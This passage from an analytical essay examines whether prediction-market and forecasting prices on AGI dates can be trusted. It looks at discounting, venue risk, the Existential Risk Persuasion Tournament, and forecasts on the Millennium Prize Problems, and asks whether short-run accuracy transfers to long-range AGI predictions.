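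One reply is that traders can sell before AGI arrives and spend the money while it is still useful. Suppose news will come well before the outcome and either raise the 50% chance to 90% or cut it to 10%. With *w* at one half, the price would move to about 82 or 5 cents, an average of 43.5. Someone who plans to sell on the news can therefore pay up to 43.5 cents now, well above 33. The more clearly the news settles the question, the closer this limit gets to 50 cents. The reply is weaker if AGI arrives suddenly or if early holders can't find buyers.

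The value of *w* also depends on what the contract counts as AGI. Kalshi's contracts pay on a company's statement, which would not by itself stop money from being useful. Brockman's remarks at the GPT-6 Astra briefing raised no doubt about whether dollars would remain useful. For contracts like these, *w* is probably close to 1, but it could be much lower for a contract on machines that can do all human work. Metaculus forecasters earn scores and medals instead of money, so their rewards don't depend on money keeping its value, although scores would also be useless after a catastrophe.

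Some traders may value a dollar more if AGI arrives. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten had bet on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election as insurance, because they expected his victory to make the world worse. Office workers who fear losing their jobs to AI could buy Yes on AGI for the same reason. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to them after AGI, they would pay up to 67 cents for a $1 contract that they thought had a 50% chance of paying out. The overall direction of the bias therefore depends on who trades. The argument that AGI contracts are underpriced fits people who expect extinction or vast wealth better than people who expect unemployment.

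### Thin trading and venue failure

A price outside the range can also persist if correcting it earns too little to justify the effort. If a trader puts $1,000 into No at 86 cents on the OpenAI contract for 2026 and the true chance of Yes is 5%, the expected profit is about $105 before fees. That is little money for the work of figuring out what OpenAI might say and how Polymarket would rule on it. A larger bet would move the price against the trader, because so little money was available to trade against.

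Page and Clemen found no sign that low volume made Intrade's prices worse. But they had excluded markets with fewer than five trades or ten contracts, and a quarter of the remaining markets had fewer than about 860 contracts. Their result suggests that quiet markets are not systematically biased, though a single price in a quiet market may still be inaccurate.

Traders in long contracts also have to consider whether the venue will still be there to pay them. *Polymarket paused international trading after a security issue involving a third-party provider* (Huamani, 2026) describes a halt of about an hour on 29 October. *Polymarket Just Can't Stop Getting Hacked Over and Over Again* (Landymore, 2026) reports that hackers had taken millions of dollars from hundreds of users' wallets. Polymarket promised to reimburse everyone affected. Two weeks after the halt, the company confirmed layoffs in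 its marketing, customer experience and engineering teams (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Polymarket confirms layoffs as prediction market giant undergoes major restructuring*). A trader buying a four-year contract has to allow for several more years of such events, though neither the hack nor the layoffs mean that Polymarket is about to fail.

The chance that a venue fails works like a higher interest rate. If a venue has a 2% chance each year of collapsing and paying nothing, the four-year discount factor falls from 0.823 to 0.759. For an event with a 5% chance of happening, this raises the top of the price range from 21.8 to 27.9 cents.

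Even an orderly closure of a venue can deprive traders of the reward for being right. When Manifold shut its cash markets, it paid people at current prices, so a trader who had spotted a mispricing earned nothing from it unless the price had already moved in their favor.

The risk of an unexpected ruling also remains until settlement. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform by the end of the year. The company opened it to a small group of testers, traders disagreed over whether that counted as a launch, and the question went to a token vote. If traders can dispute whether a venue has launched its own platform, they have good reason to want extra compensation for holding a contract on AGI.

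### How far an AGI-date price could move

The same calculation can start from a price and find the probabilities at which nobody would have a reason to correct that price. The table shows these probabilities for three AGI contracts, using the interest and fees described above, with Polymarket's lower fee from before November. The calculation assumes that an announcement is equally likely at any time before the deadline and that Yes pays out as soon as the announcement is made.

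| Contract | Price | Time left | Probabilities if traders want 5% a year | Probabilities if traders want 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before 2027, Polymarket | 14% | 7½ months | 10.8% to 14.7% | 8.2% to 14.9% |
| OpenAI before 2030, Kalshi | 44% | 3.7 years | 39% to 47% | 27% to 51% |
| Any company before 2031, Kalshi | 73% | 4.5 years | 70% to 77% | 62% to 85% |

Delay and fees could have made the 14% price too high by about 3 to 6 points, but hardly too low. The possible error in the 44% price is also larger on the high side. The 73% price could be wrong by about 4 points in either direction, or about 12 if traders want a 10% annual return. The drift towards 50% that Page and Clemen describe would make the 73% price too low.

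If money lost value after AGI, all three true probabilities would be higher than these figures. The effect is small if dollars keep nine-tenths of their value, since prices of 73% and 44% would then correspond to probabilities of 75% and 47%. If dollars lost half their value, the same prices would correspond to 84% and 61%, but so large a loss is hard to believe for contracts that pay on an announcement. Thin trading could add an error of any size in either direction, because these limits hold only if somebody is watching the price and has enough at stake to act.

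## Whether accuracy on near-term AI questions carries over to AGI dates

Adjusting an AGI-date price for interest and fees brings it closer to what traders believe, but doesn't make that belief correct. Premise 3 is that similar factors decide the settled AI questions and AGI-date contracts. If they don't, a trader could have an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores and product launches and still have no idea when AGI will arrive.

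### Arguments for and against transfer

One reason to expect accuracy to carry over is that the venues draw on the same pool of traders for near-term AI contracts and AGI-date contracts. Traders who have learned to read the rules closely, start from base rates and distrust company promises will presumably do the same on a contract that runs to 2030. Traders who keep making mistakes on short contracts also lose money, so they have less to bet on long ones.

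Another reason is that some near-term questions concern steps towards AGI. Metaculus's AGI question requires a single system to average 90% on MMLU and complete a robotics task, among other things, and an event with several requirements can't be more likely than any one of them. A forecaster who gives the MMLU score a 10% chance by some date must therefore give AGI, as Metaculus defines it, at most 10% by that date. Large errors on the steps carry over to the AGI forecast, but accuracy carries over less easily, because a forecaster can be right about MMLU and wrong about the robotics task.

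Accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to AGI dates, because leaks and visible trends help traders much less with contracts for 2031 than with contracts that settle within months. AGI is also harder to define than a leaderboard score. Traders who bet on monthly leaderboards can learn from twelve results a year, while traders in AGI dates may wait years for one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

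The best test of these arguments comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes its 169 participants, who included 80 superforecasters with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests and 89 experts. They went through four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

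The tournament had 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
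|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general records, did worse. Their habits evidently didn't carry over from other subjects to AI, at least for forecasts two to three years ahead. This counts against the first argument for transfer, although AI benchmarks are more closely related to AGI than world affairs are to AI.

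The table also shows how much the outcomes should change a reader's trust in each group. The experts gave olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so that result alone favours the experts by that factor. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives a factor of about 65, which is far too high. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would.

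Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which is close to forecasting an AGI date. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. Giving the experts 3.7 times as much weight produces a combined forecast of about 7%. Even a factor of 65 would raise it only to just under 9%, since no weighted average can exceed the higher forecast. If both groups made the same mistake about the pace of AI, favoring one over the other can't correct it.

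Forecasters also overestimated progress on some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that forecasters underestimate technological progress would have made them worse.

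Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule but didn't beat trend extrapolation.

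Much of the accuracy on short-range AI questions seems to require no special insight, since a trader can do well by extending a trend in benchmark scores a few months. This method doesn't carry over directly to AGI dates because AGI has no score to extend, and forecasters disagree mostly about what to use instead.

### What the missing correlation shows

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy up to 2025 therefore gave no reason to favor either the worried participants or the relaxed ones.

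The tournament compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100. It couldn't measure long-run accuracy because nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right, so it doesn't show that short-run skill has no bearing on long-run accuracy. The correlation would still be zero if skilled forecasters were better at judging long-run risks but the evidence available in 2022 left even them divided.

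A weak correlation might also have escaped notice. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to reach the usual threshold of significance. Luck in the short-run scores makes this harder, because

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from skill. If that share was a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Thirty-eight questions, many about energy or weapons, can't have measured skill at forecasting AI very precisely.

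The tournament's results don't support people on either side of the argument about AI risk who cite their forecasting records as a reason to believe them about the end of the century. The results are weaker evidence about market prices, which combine many people's views and change with the news, whereas the tournament's forecasts have been fixed since October 2022.

Another Forecasting Research Institute study brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Such questions take a deliberate search to find, so ordinary benchmark and launch contracts won't necessarily include them.

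### Studies of forecasts made decades ahead

Few researchers have been able to score forecasts over ten years or more. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, found that past forecasting exercises could teach very little about accuracy over such periods. Forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely to judge and had rarely attached probabilities. Most exercises also lacked a simple baseline, so a good result might only mean that the questions were easy. The review is therefore a reason to be uncertain about long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that they fail.

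In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer forecast periods on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

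That last finding is some of the best support for transfer. It suggests that forecasters who have shown an edge over the short run are more likely to judge well over longer periods. The experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI benchmarks might be such an edge. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and most countries never try, so a specialist in 1988 could name the likely candidates. AI changed far more between 2022 and 2026 than the list of nuclear powers did in 25 years.

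The Metaculus record on AI questions also got worse further from resolution, though on very few questions.

### Markets on the Millennium Prize Problems

Few long-dated AI contracts have come due, but markets on famous mathematical problems are close substitutes. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026, OpenAI solved a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

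*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

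Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. Metaculus' 2021 essay *Riemann Hypothesis* gives a community median of 2067, and four years later the median had only moved to about 2060. Traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* were less pessimistic, but there were very few of them. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that unnamed forecasters still put the date at 2035 a week before the proof.

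| Source of forecast | When read | Time before the proof | Forecast for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2021 | About 5 years | Median 2067 |
| Manifold | October 2025 | 13 months | 14% by 2028 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 12 months | Median December 2059 |
| Manifold | February 2026 | 9 months | 25% by 2028 |
| Forecasters cited by Yudkowsky | November 2026 | 1 week | 2035 |

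In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a proof was December 2059, based on only 21 forecasters. If the chance is the same every year, that median implies about a 2% chance of a proof within the next twelve months.

Mathematicians' forecasts were no better. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and prediction markets gave low odds on the Riemann hypothesis.

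Contracts covering the Millennium problems in general did somewhat better. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had reached 58% by January 2025, with 182 forecasters. Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* required a proof recognized by the Clay Institute before 2030. The rest were specifically about AI, Navier–Stokes or the prize: Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, a Navier–Stokes market listed on Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, and the Kalshi contract in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*.

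| What had to happen | Venue | Yes price | Time before the Navier–Stokes solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any further problem solved before 2028 | Metaculus | 58% (by January 2025) | At least 20 months |
| Any further problem solved before 2030 | Manifold | 39% (February 2025), 47% (April), 41% (May) | 19 to 16 months |
| AI solves one by the end of 2028 | Manifold | 24% (April 2025) | 17 months |
| AI solves one before 2030 | Manifold | 31% (July 2025) | 14 months |
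| Navier–Stokes solved by 2030 | Manifold | 27% (June 2026) | 3 months |
| Clay awards a prize before 2030 | Kalshi | 38% (June 2026) | 3 months |

Most of these prices look too low in hindsight, but none was absurd. The timing they implied looks worse than the overall probabilities. If traders spread the 27% for Navier–Stokes evenly up to 2030, they gave only about a 2% chance to the three months in which the solution came.

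These prices look too low partly because contracts that settle early tend to be those where the event happened, and four Millennium problems remain open. The two solutions also came within about two months of each other, from the same wave of AI progress, so they are hardly independent tests.

### How little the short-dated questions revealed

clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether this would happen before July 2025. In November 2024, the community gave it 1%. Manifold had a similar market that resolved No. A 1% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001, which is nearly perfect, but someone who expected the first solution in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2060 would both have said 1%. The good score therefore could not tell anyone which of the two to believe about the later date.

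A contract can also resolve in line with its price even when traders misjudged how soon a problem would be solved. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in December 2025 and 3% in April 2026. It should resolve No because Anthropic's proof came first. Some traders may have bought No because they expected another company to prove the hypothesis first, and others because they thought nobody would prove it for decades, but both groups receive the same payout.

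Public news from the companies was little help even for predictions a few months ahead. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The proof came just over three months later. A failed attempt is usually a reason to expect a longer wait, so this news would have misled a careful trader.

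Long-dated forecasts can also go without correction for months. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked when a solution would be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median moved later, from August 2035 in August 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, even though OpenAI had resolved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in between. Only 17 or 18 people had forecast. Some may never have returned to update, and they would have lost little by staying away, since no result was due for years.

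Prices also differed widely between thin markets on the same subject. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance for the years 2025 to 2029, while a market with almost the same title gave 55%.

### How one assumption can move a date by decades

The 2021 Metaculus essay shows how a forecast can arrive at a date like 2067. One of its calculations assumes that a solution results from accumulated research effort. If effort had grown by 2% a year since 1859, the total by 2021 would equal about 50 years of work at the 2021 level. A standard rule for events that have never happened then gives a chance of about 1 in 50 per year. The median wait is 50 × ln 2, or about 35 years, which leads to 2056.

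The essay's other calculation uses all seven Millennium problems. Each had been open for 21 years and one had been solved, so the rule gives (1 + 1)/(21 × 7 + 2), or 1.34% a year for each problem, and a median of 2073. Both calculations imply a 6% to 10% chance that someone would settle the hypothesis within five years, so the proof in 2026 would have been surprising but not extraordinary.

Both calculations also assume that people will keep doing mathematics at roughly the old rate. If AI had instead multiplied that effort tenfold from the start of 2024, and nothing else changed, the first calculation would give a median of early 2027, almost 30 years earlier.

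Traders argued over this assumption in the Manifold market *Will at least 4 of the 7 Millennium Problems be solved*, which runs until 2040. One expected AI to do several orders of magnitude more top-level mathematical work over the next 15 years than people had ever done. Another replied that this ignored what the problems require. This trader said existing AI methods were good at constructing an object that meets known criteria, and that of the six open problems, only Navier–Stokes might be solved that way. The first trader answered that people who argue from the limits of current methods have repeatedly underestimated AI.

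The Riemann proof supports the trader who reasoned from the amount of effort. But the two traders disagreed about how AI research would develop, and neither could have settled that by citing a good record of forecasting this year's benchmark scores. Forecasts of AGI dates depend heavily on a similar assumption about how much AI will speed up AI research.

An argument in the same discussion supports transfer. A trader noticed that one market gave a 70% chance that at least two of the problems would be solved by 2040, and another gave 50% for at least four. Together these implied that if at least two were solved, there was a 71% chance (50/70) that at least four would be. The trader thought this absurd, believing that work on one problem doesn't help with the others. Others replied that a general ability to do mathematics would solve several of them, and two were in fact solved in quick succession.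 If abilities rise together in this way, progress on near-term questions is evidence about more distant ones, but a long list of near-term successes may also reflect a single cause.

Experts were also cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI did so in about a year. The paper attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's uncertainty, so even a panel of specialists offers no single view that a market could adopt.

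### Why a solved problem may not settle a contract

The prices on mathematical problems also depended on rulings. Kalshi's contract requires the Clay Institute to announce a prize, and its prices in June 2026 implied only a 3% chance of an award before 2027 and a 13% chance before 2028. The contract may well resolve No for both dates, even though AI solved two of the problems that year, because Clay's rules require a two-year wait after publication. Clay awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, seven years after the proof was complete.

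Manifold's contract on a Riemann proof by 2028 requires publication in a prestigious journal, but Alpöge released computer code without a conventional paper. The 25% price from February 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.56 if a journal publishes the proof in time and 0.06 if the journals are too slow.

### Two forecasters who agree about benchmarks

Even perfect accuracy on near-term questions would not settle some disagreements about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time of their exchange, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. They disagree more about what high benchmark scores mean than about how fast scores will rise.

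Suppose two forecasters with views like these both expect AI to match experts on tests of AI research in 2028. The first thinks that such a system could soon do the research itself, and expects AGI in 2031. The second thinks that the tests leave out most of what makes the work hard, and expects AGI in 2053. Both would give every benchmark contract the same price, so they would finish with identical Brier scores.

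Under Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by the ratio of the probability the first gave that result to the probability the second gave it. If both gave it 60%, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand such results.

The second forecaster has a reasonable case. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code and many people working at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster makes a related argument. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which face different regulations in each new city.

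Questions about AI's effects should separate the two better than questions about its benchmark scores, but the results so far are mixed. Respondents to the AI Digest survey greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025, which suggests AI became useful sooner than they thought. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

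The next results from the 2022 tournament, due in 2030, include the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Large changes in either would be hard to reconcile with AGI arriving only in the 2050s. Small changes would count against the first forecaster's date of 2031, but most of the time until that date would already have passed.

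The two forecasters could even agree on the price of Kalshi's announcement contracts, since a company may claim AGI by 2030 whether or not it has built it.
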